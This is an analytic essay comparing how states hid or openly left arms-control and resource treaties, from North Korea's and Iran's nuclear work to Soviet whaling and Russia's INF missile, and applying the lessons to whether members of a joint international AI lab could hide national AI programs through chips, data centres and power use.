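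In this case, therefore, there was plenty of public discussion about leaving. North Korea's threat to leave worked rather well as voice. After a crisis in 1994, when the United States pursued sanctions and considered bombing Yongbyon, the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium work, and in return it would get two modern power reactors and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year, which a member that had simply kept the rules would not have received.

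For the next eight years, North Korea would have lost the oil and the promised reactors if it had left. It stayed and kept the plutonium freeze, but began buying uranium enrichment technology from the network of the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan. This seems to support the hypothesis, since a state with valuable benefits to lose turned to a forbidden activity that was easier to hide. However, the penalty did restrain North Korea. Yongbyon could have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs in that time, while the enrichment program was still at an early stage. The reactors were also years behind schedule, so North Korea may have pursued enrichment as a fallback in case the other side failed to deliver.

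American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment in October 2002, and the oil shipments stopped in the following weeks. North Korea sent the inspectors home at the end of December. On 10 January 2003 it announced it was leaving the NPT effective the next day, arguing that 89 days of its notice period had already run in 1993.

Flatoff calls this withdrawal illegal because North Korea did not give proper notice, and Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise it as legitimate. The dispute has made little practical difference. The Security Council discussed the withdrawal that April and expressed concern, but it imposed no sanctions until 2006, when it punished North Korea for testing missiles and then a nuclear device, not for withdrawing. China protected North Korea from anything much harsher, which is why Narang classes it as a sheltered pursuer rather than a hider.

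Bednar's argument for making exit unattractive fits this case well. North Korea cheated first, and each time others caught it, it moved to withdraw to escape the consequences. A longer notice period might have helped a little by giving others more time to bargain, but it would not have stopped a government willing to claim that it had already served 89 days of notice ten years earlier.

### Iran's undeclared work

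Iran ratified the NPT in 1970, under the Shah. In the mid-1980s, during the war with Iraq, the Islamic Republic began working on uranium enrichment, and it later bought centrifuge designs and parts from Khan's network. It imported about 1.8 tonnes of uranium from China in 1991 without telling the IAEA and used some of it in undeclared experiments. The IAEA has concluded that Iran ran a coordinated effort on nuclear explosives before the end of 2003.

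An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The plant was not clearly a breach, because the rules Iran then followed required it to declare a new facility only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Over the following year, inspectors used records, interviews and dust samples to establish the secret import and the experiments, which were breaches. Western intelligence services found a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, before Iran declared it in September 2009.

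Iran said it had to act discreetly because the United States had blocked its open attempts to buy nuclear technology. This explanation is self-serving but partly true, since American pressure had ended several deals with foreign suppliers. Iran didn't mention the penalties for leaving the NPT, and there is little sign that they drove the early secrecy. It wanted to keep buying, and to have the technology working before anyone could interfere. In early 2006, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad hinted that Iran might leave the treaty, but by then the secret work had come to light and the matter was heading for the Security Council.

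Since June 2025 the threats have become far more frequent. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined in. Inspectors still have not visited the plant. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency told its members in November 2026 that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

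Three days after the bombing began, Reuters' *Iran foreign ministry says parliament is preparing bill to leave NPT* (2025) reported the first of several moves toward withdrawal, none of which has gone through. Iran instead passed a law suspending its cooperation with the IAEA. The next day, the foreign minister said the country remained committed to the treaty, according to The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that when UN sanctions returned in September, President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would not leave in response. In November, the IAEA's board passed a resolution critical of Iran, and Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections would resume, according to Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025).

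Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A month later an Iranian member of parliament introduced another bill to withdraw from the NPT. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war in June, but the 60 days set aside for negotiations ended in August without a clear result. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) summarised a September interview in which Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran had not decided whether to leave. Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026) reported that by 1 November Rezaei was suggesting Iran could leave if hostilities resumed.

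On 23 November Iran's foreign ministry said it had received no decision to leave the NPT and that Iran was still a party, according to Vesti.az's *Багаи*. RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) reported that the head of parliament's security committee said the same day that several withdrawal bills were ready and waiting for the leadership. Inspectors were still shut out of the bombed sites. Iran said it could not discuss monitoring while under military threat, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

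### Why Iran threatens to leave and stays

Analysts interviewed for DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) thought that threatening to leave the treaty was more useful to Iran than leaving it. Shahin Modarres, a security analyst, argued that staying in while limiting inspections keeps others uncertain about Iran's capabilities and intentions, whereas withdrawal would look like a declaration of intent. Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, expected withdrawal to bring more economic pressure and perhaps another attack. Withdrawal could also complicate Russia's work at the Bushehr power station.

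The three months' notice adds to the danger. It gives the other members time to talk a state out of leaving, but it also gives Israel and the United States time to act against the state before it has gained anything from leaving. For a state that fears attack, the notice period may be the strongest deterrent to leaving in an exit clause, though designers of these clauses usually treat it as a mild restriction. A joint AI lab with a long notice period could create the same problem if a departing member expected its rivals to sabotage its data centres before it was free to build.

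Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons-grade material at about 90%. Inspectors have been unable to verify where much of it is. The stockpile is a large part of why Iran's withdrawal from the NPT would be so alarming. Japan, which has no such dispute behind it, would probably face lighter penalties for leaving, though still substantial ones.

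For Iran, the hypothesis therefore partly reverses cause and effect. Hidden work in earlier decades destroyed trust, and that distrust later increased the penalties for leaving.

The attacks have also changed what Iran gains by staying in the NPT. *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, describes calls to reconsider membership on the grounds that membership and inspections did not protect Iran's nuclear sites. Some of these calls came from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader. If leaders expect to be bombed whether they stay or leave, they have less reason to stay. Iran had still not left by late November 2026, after two wars and the return of UN sanctions.

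Iran is now mostly withdrawing selectively and in the open, since everyone knows it has shut the inspectors out. It is still hiding the location of the uranium and the state of the Isfahan plant. The expectation of a heavy penalty for leaving the treaty probably helps sustain this arrangement, which gives the hypothesis some support. But Iran also stays because it uses its membership as a bargaining chip, which it would lose by leaving.

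### Brazil's program beside a joint one

In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight power reactors, along with the technology to enrich uranium and reprocess used fuel. Brazil's military government wanted control of the whole fuel cycle because the United States had recently become an unreliable supplier of enriched uranium. The IAEA would inspect everything the partnership produced.

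Brazil rejected the NPT as unfair to states without nuclear weapons and did not join until 1998. It could also have cancelled the German contracts. It would have lost the reactors and much of the money already spent, but no treaty partner would have imposed sanctions.

The partnership disappointed the Brazilians early on. They had wanted gas centrifuges for enrichment, but the Netherlands, which shared the technology with West Germany and Britain, objected. The Germans offered the jet nozzle method instead, which used a great deal of electricity and had never worked on a commercial scale. Inspections also meant that Brazil could not use the German technology for a bomb or any other work it wanted to keep secret from foreigners.

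From the late 1970s the armed forces ran what Brazilians came to call the parallel program. The navy developed its own centrifuges with scientists at a research institute in São Paulo, mainly to fuel a future submarine. The air force worked on laser enrichment, and the army on a reactor suited to making plutonium. Part of the money came through secret bank accounts. The open program had paid to train a generation of nuclear engineers, and some of their knowledge was useful to the military.

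In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* revealed that the air force had dug a deep shaft at a base in the Amazon region, apparently suitable for a nuclear test. A year later President José Sarney announced that Brazil had mastered uranium enrichment, after telling Argentina, Brazil's old rival, in advance. In 1990 a new president, Fernando Collor, ceremonially closed the shaft by throwing in a shovelful of lime. Brazil and Argentina set up mutual inspections the next year.

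Brazil never built a weapon, and historians still disagree about how many of its officers wanted one. Narang counts it as a hedger.

Most of this was not a covert parallel program under the definition used for a joint AI lab, because it did not break an obligation. Brazil had promised to allow inspections of German technology and anything derived from it, but it had not promised to forgo building its own centrifuges. The government could lawfully have announced the navy's project in 1979, but kept it secret for eight years.

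Brazil probably kept the program secret because of states outside the partnership. A 1978 American law cut off nuclear exports to countries that did not accept inspection of all their nuclear work, and other suppliers were becoming stricter. A public announcement could have made it harder to buy parts, alarmed Argentina and embarrassed the Germans, who had defended the deal against American criticism. Secrecy gave the navy time to get the centrifuges working, so by the time Sarney disclosed the program, suppliers could do little to prevent it.

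Heavy penalties for leaving therefore can't explain Brazil's secrecy. Brazil stayed in the partnership for the reactors and the training, and it hid its other nuclear work because others might have obstructed it. Likewise, if a joint AI lab allows members to train their own models openly, they will still hide those projects if chip exporters punish any member that declares one.

Brazil's dissatisfaction also began with what the partnership withheld. A member of a joint lab would be in a similar position if it received only limited access to the shared models, or if its engineers learned a great deal but could not apply it at home. It might be content to stay for decades and still build the missing part for itself.

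## Hidden programs and open withdrawals where leaving was cheap

If heavy exit penalties drive states into secrecy, states that can leave an agreement with little penalty should leave it openly. Some have done so. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave a naval treaty, the United States left a missile defence treaty in 2002, and five European states gave notice under the landmine convention in 2025. But the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons program while party to a treaty that it could have left in three months, and it hid a third of its whale catch from a commission whose decisions it could lawfully reject.

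"Cheap" here means that the agreement set no penalty for leaving and that other states seemed unlikely to impose sanctions. Those states might still have built the same weapons in response, which complicates the comparison.

### Soviet biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, making or keeping biological weapons. A member may leave on the same grounds as under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with three months' notice. That is a short wait, since Finke puts even a four-month notice period at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements.

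The convention has no inspectors. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that Britain's draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, but that the United States and the Soviet Union removed both. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's existing program. The program grew to include 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven of the facilities were standby factories that together could have started producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. The program became a breach when the convention took effect in 1975, and it continued until at least 1992.

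The Soviet Union had chosen the weapons before it signed, and it could have stayed out altogether, as France and China did until 1984. It therefore wasn't a disappointed member that stayed in because the penalties for leaving were too heavy.

Documents on the decision remain secret. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, reconstructed it largely from interviews with scientists who had worked in the program. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West, and he won over the leadership by stressing the military uses of genetic engineering. Soviet officials also distrusted President Nixon's announcement in 1969 that the United States was giving up its own biological weapons. The KGB told weapons scientists that the American program continued in secret. (American agencies had actually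 spread that story themselves, through a double agent, until mid-1971. Leitenberg concluded from his own interviews that it did not affect the Soviet decision.)

Leaving openly would have gained the Soviet Union little. If the Americans had stopped their program, a Soviet withdrawal might have led them to restart it. If they were secretly continuing it, a withdrawal would have given them an excuse to do so openly.

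Discovery was unlikely, and the punishment was light. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and the United States suspected otherwise but couldn't prove it. The secret came out only after the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain in 1989. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the program but repeatedly denied it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992 under American pressure, and Western governments later helped pay to convert some of the facilities to civilian work. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

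### Soviet whaling

Under the whaling convention of 1946, a member could leave on 30 June of any year if it gave notice by 1 January. It could also stay and exempt itself from a decision of the International Whaling Commission by objecting within 90 days. The Soviet Union used this objection procedure many times, and from 1948 it also falsified its catch reports. In *Too Much Is Never Enough*, Ivashchenko and Clapham compared the figures it submitted with records from Soviet archives.

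| Whales killed by Soviet fleets | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic, 1946–86 | 185,768 | 338,336 |
| Humpbacks within the Antarctic total | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| North Pacific, 1948–79 | 169,615 | 194,177 |
| Both oceans | 355,383 | 532,513 |

The difference is 177,130 whales, or one in three. Their own summary gives 178,726. The North Pacific total includes an estimate for years with missing data. *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* gives a minimum of 190,183 without such an estimate.

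A public objection would have been legal, but competitors could then have objected too and taken more whales, whereas a secret breach kept them bound by the limits. In the mid-1950s the Soviet delegation supported lower catch limits and scolded the countries that objected to them. By 1960 Norwegian whalers suspected that the Soviets favoured strict rules because only their rivals would obey them.

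Much of the cheating, however, came from production targets and had little to do with strategy. State planners set the targets without regard to the number of whales left, and crews that met them earned bonuses of 25% to 60% of their salaries. The next year's target was often based on what those crews had just produced. In 1966, inspectors on one fleet recorded that 73% of the catch broke the rules and that the fleet still missed its target. The inspectors were Soviet officials, and when they tried to enforce the rules, the ministry told them to help fulfil the plan. A joint AI lab might face a similar problem if a member's defence ministry or national laboratory had its own targets, because that body could begin forbidden work without the government ever weighing the consequences of withdrawal.

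Other members did leave. Norway and the Netherlands withdrew in 1959 because the main whaling countries couldn't agree on how to divide the catch. Ivashchenko and Clapham count Japan among the states that left, but a treaty note in *Amendments To The Schedule* records that Japan gave notice on 6 February and cancelled it on 29 June, the day before it would have taken effect. Leaving served partly as a way to press for change. In 1962 the five countries agreed on national shares, and the Netherlands got 6%, more than its fleet could catch. The Netherlands left again in 1970, according to the United Nations' *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1970).

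Easy exit also helped the Soviet Union avoid exposure. Other whaling nations had several reasons to be suspicious. The Soviet Union was sending four fleets to the Antarctic when two could easily have caught its share, and humpbacks were vanishing from the waters around Australia and New Zealand. Soviet fleets also returned two tags that scientists had fired into humpbacks, but reported finding them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. Nobody made a formal accusation at the commission, for fear that the Soviet Union would leave. The convention also had no procedure for reporting another member's violations.

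Light exit penalties have a drawback that the hypothesis omits. Other members may be reluctant to investigate a member that can easily leave, which lowers both the probability of detecting a hidden program and the expected punishment.

Norway first proposed international observers in 1954. The Soviet Union helped delay them for 17 years, at one point insisting that only observers from communist countries could board its ships. The reason is in a secret Soviet report from 1961, which estimated that 60% of the whales Soviet fleets killed in the Antarctic were taken illegally, and that the fleets would have to stop taking those whales if observers came aboard. In the last season before observers arrived, three Soviet fleets took more than twice their Antarctic quota. After 1972 the large illegal catches stopped, though some falsification continued for a few years.

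The exit terms were the same before and after 1972, so they can't explain the change. Detection probably does, especially since Soviet officials had predicted its effect eleven years earlier. The evidence is a little weaker because far fewer whales were left to catch by 1972, and because the observers on Soviet ships were Japanese and some of them ignored violations while Japan was buying Soviet whale meat.

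### Russia's banned missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Either side could leave on six months' notice. Each side's right to inspect the other's sites ended in 2001, according to Brookings' *The INF Treaty, Russian Compliance and the U.S. Policy Response*.

Russian officials discussed leaving the treaty several years before the United States accused Russia of cheating. The earliest evidence is second-hand, from Russian media reports in 2005 that Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov had asked the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for his views on a possible Russian withdrawal. The evidence from 2007 is firmer. Carnegie Endowment (2007) reported that Ivanov and the chief of the general staff publicly called for Russia to leave in February. Robert Gates, Rumsfeld's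 successor, later told the Senate that the Russian defence minister had raised the idea with him that year, according to testimony quoted in Washington Free Beacon's *Gates*. Gates said the minister complained that only the United States and Russia were barred from having such missiles, and said Russia would point its own towards Iran and China. Gottemoeller (2007) reported that in October President Vladimir Putin repeated the threat to leave unless other countries accepted the same limits. Later that month Russia and the United States jointly reaffirmed the treaty at the United Nations.

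The best public account of the 9M729 missile is *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, a briefing from 2018. Russia probably began developing the missile in secret by the mid-2000s. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then tested the same missile over shorter distances from a mobile one. Each test could pass as legal, but together they let Russia develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

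The United States saw tests in 2008 but needed several years to work out what they were. It raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it in 2014. Russia acknowledged that the missile existed only after the United States published its name in 2017, and still denied that its range was illegal. The United States has kept much of its evidence secret, though its NATO allies supported the finding.

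If Coats's dates are right, Russia was already working on the missile around the time its officials began to talk about leaving. It therefore doesn't seem to have turned to cheating because it tried to leave lawfully and couldn't.

Nobody had threatened Russia with sanctions for using the exit clause. But a Russian withdrawal would have freed the United States to put similar missiles in Europe, and Coats thought Russia wanted to keep the Americans constrained while it built its own. In 2014 the Brookings testimony predicted that Moscow would prefer Washington to end the treaty and take the blame. The Americans withdrew first, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019, according to NTI.

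In December 2007, during the same period, Russia openly stopped implementing another agreement, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft. Inspectors from other members regularly visited Russian bases under that treaty, and large armoured units are hard to conceal even without inspections. NATO's forces were also well below their limits, so Russia had less to fear from releasing NATO from them. Gottemoeller shows that Russian officials reminded the Americans of the plan to stop implementing the treaty in the same month that Putin threatened to leave the INF Treaty. By contrast, if the American account is correct, Russia violated the INF Treaty in secret, at a time when no inspectors were present under it.

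### States that gave notice

| State and agreement | Notice given | Took effect | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Washington Naval Treaty | 29 December 1934 | 31 December 1936 | Unequal limits on fleets |
| United States, Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | Missile threats from hostile states and terrorists |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, landmine convention | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Military threat from Russia |
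| Finland, landmine convention | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Military threat from Russia |
| Poland, landmine convention | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Military threat from Russia |

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. Japan's navy resented the ratio, and the government demanded equality. The treaty set no penalty for leaving, but it required two years' notice, and one state's departure ended it for everyone. Japan was already leaving the League of Nations. Helfer notes that several states avoided even the League's mild sanctions by leaving it.

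Japan did prepare before it gave notice of withdrawal. In October 1934 the naval staff asked for designs of what became the Yamato class, battleships of more than 60,000 tons when the treaty's ceiling was 35,000. Designing them broke no rule, and Japan laid the first keel in November 1937, after the treaty had lapsed. But several of Japan's heavy cruisers had exceeded the limit of 10,000 tons, and it had given other governments false figures for them. Japan thus left openly to build ships that outsiders could easily count, but lied about tonnage, which they could hardly check.

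Leaving also did not make Japan more open. It built the new battleships behind screens, and in 1938 it refused to tell Britain, France and the United States how big they were. A state that left a joint AI lab lawfully might be just as secretive about what it did next.

The United States withdrew much more openly from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The 1972 agreement limited defences against long-range missiles, and President George W. Bush argued that it kept the United States from protecting itself. Igor Ivanov, Russia's foreign minister at the time, recalls in *After Ditching the INF Treaty, the U.S. Risks Further Isolation* (2018) the "tremendous efforts" that Russia's leaders made to prevent the withdrawal. But Putin's response was mild. He called the decision a mistake, said that it did not threaten Russia, and signed a new arms reduction treaty with Bush before the notice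 period ended.

There is no good evidence that the United States secretly broke the treaty before leaving. Congress had debated and funded missile defence for years. In October 2001 the Pentagon postponed some tests because they might have violated the treaty. Builders broke ground on an interceptor site in Alaska two days after the treaty ended.

The Soviet Union, by contrast, breached the same treaty in the 1980s by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not permit one. It claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space. American satellites could easily see it. The Reagan administration protested but continued to observe the treaty, and in 1990 the Soviet Union agreed to take the radar down. A state may breach a treaty even when the breach is easy to see, if it expects other states to do little about it.

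Members of the 1997 landmine convention can leave on six months' notice. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly recommended withdrawal, and Finland announced its own plan two weeks later. All five countries border Russia, which never joined. Their parliaments debated and approved withdrawal in public, and no evidence has emerged that they were secretly making or storing banned mines. Finland had destroyed more than a million of them by the end of 2015. Secrecy would also have defeated much of the mines' purpose, because a minefield can deter only invaders who know about it.

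Ukraine could not leave this way, because under the convention a withdrawal can't take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention, which has no provision for suspension. Human Rights Watch had earlier found evidence that Ukrainian forces fired banned mines around the town of Izium in 2022, and the government did not admit to it. Ukraine's case combines a barred exit with an unacknowledged breach, but a country fighting off an invasion would have had strong reasons to use the mines whatever the exit terms.

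### Exit cost against detection

The next table sorts these and the earlier cases by how much the state stood to lose by leaving and how likely discovery must have seemed to it beforehand. Several placements are debatable. For example, Brazil could have left its partnership with West Germany without sanctions, but it would have lost the reactors.

| | Detection unlikely | Detection likely |
|---|---|---|
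| **Leaving was cheap** | Hid: Soviet biological weapons, Soviet whaling before 1972, Russia's missile. Left openly: Norway and the Netherlands (whaling) | Left openly: Japan, the United States, the five landmine states. Openly stopped complying: Russia (conventional forces). Mostly complied: Soviet whaling after 1972. Broke the rules in plain view: Soviet radar |
| **Leaving was barred or costly** | Hid: Iraq, Iran, North Korea's uranium enrichment, Brazil (though its work broke no obligation) | Hid: Germany. Gave notice when confronted: North Korea over its plutonium |

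The likelihood of detection appears to matter more than exit penalties. States usually hid what they were doing when discovery was unlikely, whether the penalties for leaving were light or heavy. When discovery was likely and the penalties were light, most acted openly. These cases are strong evidence against the idea that exit penalties are the main reason for secret programs.

These cases provide less evidence about the narrower hypothesis that raising the penalty increases the number of secret programs. In the model's worked example, a higher penalty had that effect only when the probability of detection was between about 0.05 and 0.24. Most of the cases in the left-hand column may fall below that range, and most of those in the right-hand column above it. Germany might be the exception, but its occupiers would have punished open rearmament whatever the treaty's exit terms.

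Whether leaving was "cheap" also depends on what counts as an exit penalty. If the Soviet Union had left the Biological Weapons Convention, or Russia the INF Treaty, the United States could have built the same weapons, and one could fairly call that a penalty because other states would have imposed it. Both cases would then move to the bottom row, where the hypothesis predicts secret programs. The landmine states stay in the top row on either reading, because Russia was never bound by the landmine treaty. Japan complicates this explanation, though, because it withdrew even though doing so freed a much richer rival to build as many battleships as it liked.

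The founders of a joint AI lab could promise a departing member that it would face no chip embargo, but they couldn't promise that the remaining members would hold back while it raced ahead. Leaving would therefore still have some disadvantages, even under the most generous exit clause.

The bigger weakness is the choice of cases. All three examples of hiding in the top left cell come from the Soviet Union or its successor. Without them, the only cases there are Norway and the Netherlands, which withdrew openly, as the hypothesis predicts. Most of the states that hid programs were also dictatorships, and most that left openly were democracies, although Weimar Germany was a democracy that hid forbidden work. A free press makes secrets harder to keep, so the effect of government type is hard to separate from that of detection probability.

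These are also cases that people remember because something went wrong or somebody left. The table omits the many states that joined the same agreements and complied, and any that cheated without getting caught. If compliant states filled the bottom right cell, heavy exit penalties combined with good inspection might look very successful.

Comparisons within one country are more trustworthy than the table as a whole because they hold the government roughly constant. Soviet whalers cut back their illegal catch when observers came aboard. Russia was open about tanks but apparently not about missiles, and Japan was open about the number of its ships but not their weight. In each case the state was more secretive about what outsiders found harder to check. A proper test of the hypothesis would need a case where one state faced a light exit penalty and then a heavy one under the same inspections,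 but no comparable case shows this.

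## Whether a member could hide a national AI program

How easily a member could hide a serious AI program depends on what outsiders can check. Such a program needs chips, electricity, buildings with heavy cooling, skilled people, data and algorithms. Somebody has to manufacture the chips and supply the power, so outsiders have something to count or photograph. But a member can copy data and algorithms without leaving physical evidence that satellites or customs officers could detect.

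### Chips and supply records

Chips are the easiest input to follow because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. They think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore advises verifiers to follow chips from the factory onwards rather than rely on finding secret data centres.

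Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

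Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15% of them, though it looked only for large sites. It estimated that its older database of chip clusters covered 10–20% of such clusters' computing power in early 2025, with particularly poor coverage of Chinese companies.

Chip smuggling shows how much supply records can miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in violation of American export controls by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.) The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000, so outsiders found traces of much of the trade, though often after the chips had gone. A joint AI lab with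 inspectors in every member state should do better, but members would still have any chips they bought before it started.

### Buildings, cooling and power

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts (MW) and has to get rid of the same amount of heat. The computers fit in roughly 2,000 square metres, but the site needs cooling towers or large chillers that normally stand beside much bigger buildings. Satellites can see this mismatch. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container.

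Electricity records are of limited help in finding a hidden AI data centre, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load day and night. So do ordinary data centres, of which somewhere between 335 and 1,325 worldwide are above 10 MW. Inspectors would also need cooperation from the electricity company, which in many countries is owned or regulated by the government they suspect.

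These judgments assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger one would be hard to hide. They warn that the 10,000 figure comes from a single open-source analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

The size of a site determines how quickly a state could break the rules. The next table shows the observable signs alongside the time a training run would take at each of the ceilings proposed for a joint lab. The training times are based on an assumed peak of 10^15 operations a second per chip and an average of 40% of that peak.

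| H100-equivalents | Power | What outsiders might notice | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Almost nothing | 10 months | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Ordinary commercial cooling | 1 month | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusually large cooling plant | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large site and power connection | 7 hours | 10 months |

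A member could break MAGIC's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a month at a site that satellites would probably miss, while breaking MacAskill's ceiling of 10^27 would require one of the largest sites in the table for most of a year. The stricter rule is therefore much harder to police. Scher and colleagues, whose draft agreement also sets a limit of 10^24, would monitor any cluster above 16 H100s, and no satellite could find one that small.

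But the breaches that are easiest to hide would mostly bring a state little benefit. A training run of 10^24 FLOP, for example, is small by today's standards, since even DeepSeek-R1 needed more. The times in the table are minimums, because a real program also needs computing power for experiments and for running the finished model.

### People and intelligence

Some of the most useful evidence of a hidden program would come from people. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, partly because these methods have worked well in other fields and partly because a person can answer questions about almost any kind of violation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research and has a separate group of methods for covert projects.

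Suppliers are another source of evidence, since a data centre contains many specialised parts besides chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests collecting suppliers' records and checking building designs for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. It concedes that inspectors would struggle to find a well-hidden site with strong security.

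*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will produce so much noise and disinformation that human sources will become more important. An intelligence service has an interest in that conclusion, but defectors helped expose the Soviet biological weapons program and Iraq's nuclear weapons program.

### Published estimates of success

The most detailed estimates come from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China adopt Plan A, agreeing to slow AI development and open their data centres to each other's auditors. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, reports that the two governments could locate an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, and that a state secretly using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI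 systems rapidly improve their successors.

The group's range for a Chinese project is a little lower. According to a passage quoted in the comments on *Additional Research for Plan A*, a competent effort that began a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% (an 80% interval) of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later discovery. On the table's assumptions, that many chips could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about 19 days. Such a project would be slow only relative to the far greater computing power that the scenario expects elsewhere by the end of the decade.

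In a comment on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the modellers estimate about a 10% chance that the project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. In *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, one co-author estimates around a 20% risk that a covert project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the other members to act. The gap between these figures means little because they forecast different events and the forecasters say their team disagreed on the subject.

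The other 90% includes projects that nobody finds but that are still too slow by 2040, and cases where the deal collapses first, so the 10% does not imply a 90% chance of detection. In the model's worked example, hiding was better than complying only if the overall chance of discovery stayed below about 24%. For a program that took ten years, that would require a chance of discovery below 2.7% each year. For one that took two years, the limit would be about 13% each year.

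A real joint lab might be worse at detecting a hidden program than the scenario assumes. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concludes that states could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One route would require new verification hardware in the data centres and a shared facility that both sides trusted, and a lab founded next year would have neither.

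However, the estimates are for a superpower that makes its own chips. Most of the founding countries in MacAskill's draft buy theirs, and a country such as Canada or the Netherlands could hardly divert a million chips unnoticed.

### What a member learns from the lab

Membership of a joint lab would change a state's abilities, which political analysis of cheating usually takes as given. Lohn (2026) testified to a US congressional commission that China might want to steal model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), algorithms, tacit knowledge of how to train models, and chips from American AI companies. A member of a joint lab would get some of this lawfully. Its seconded engineers would learn which experiments had failed and how to keep a large training run stable, and they would keep that knowledge when they went home.

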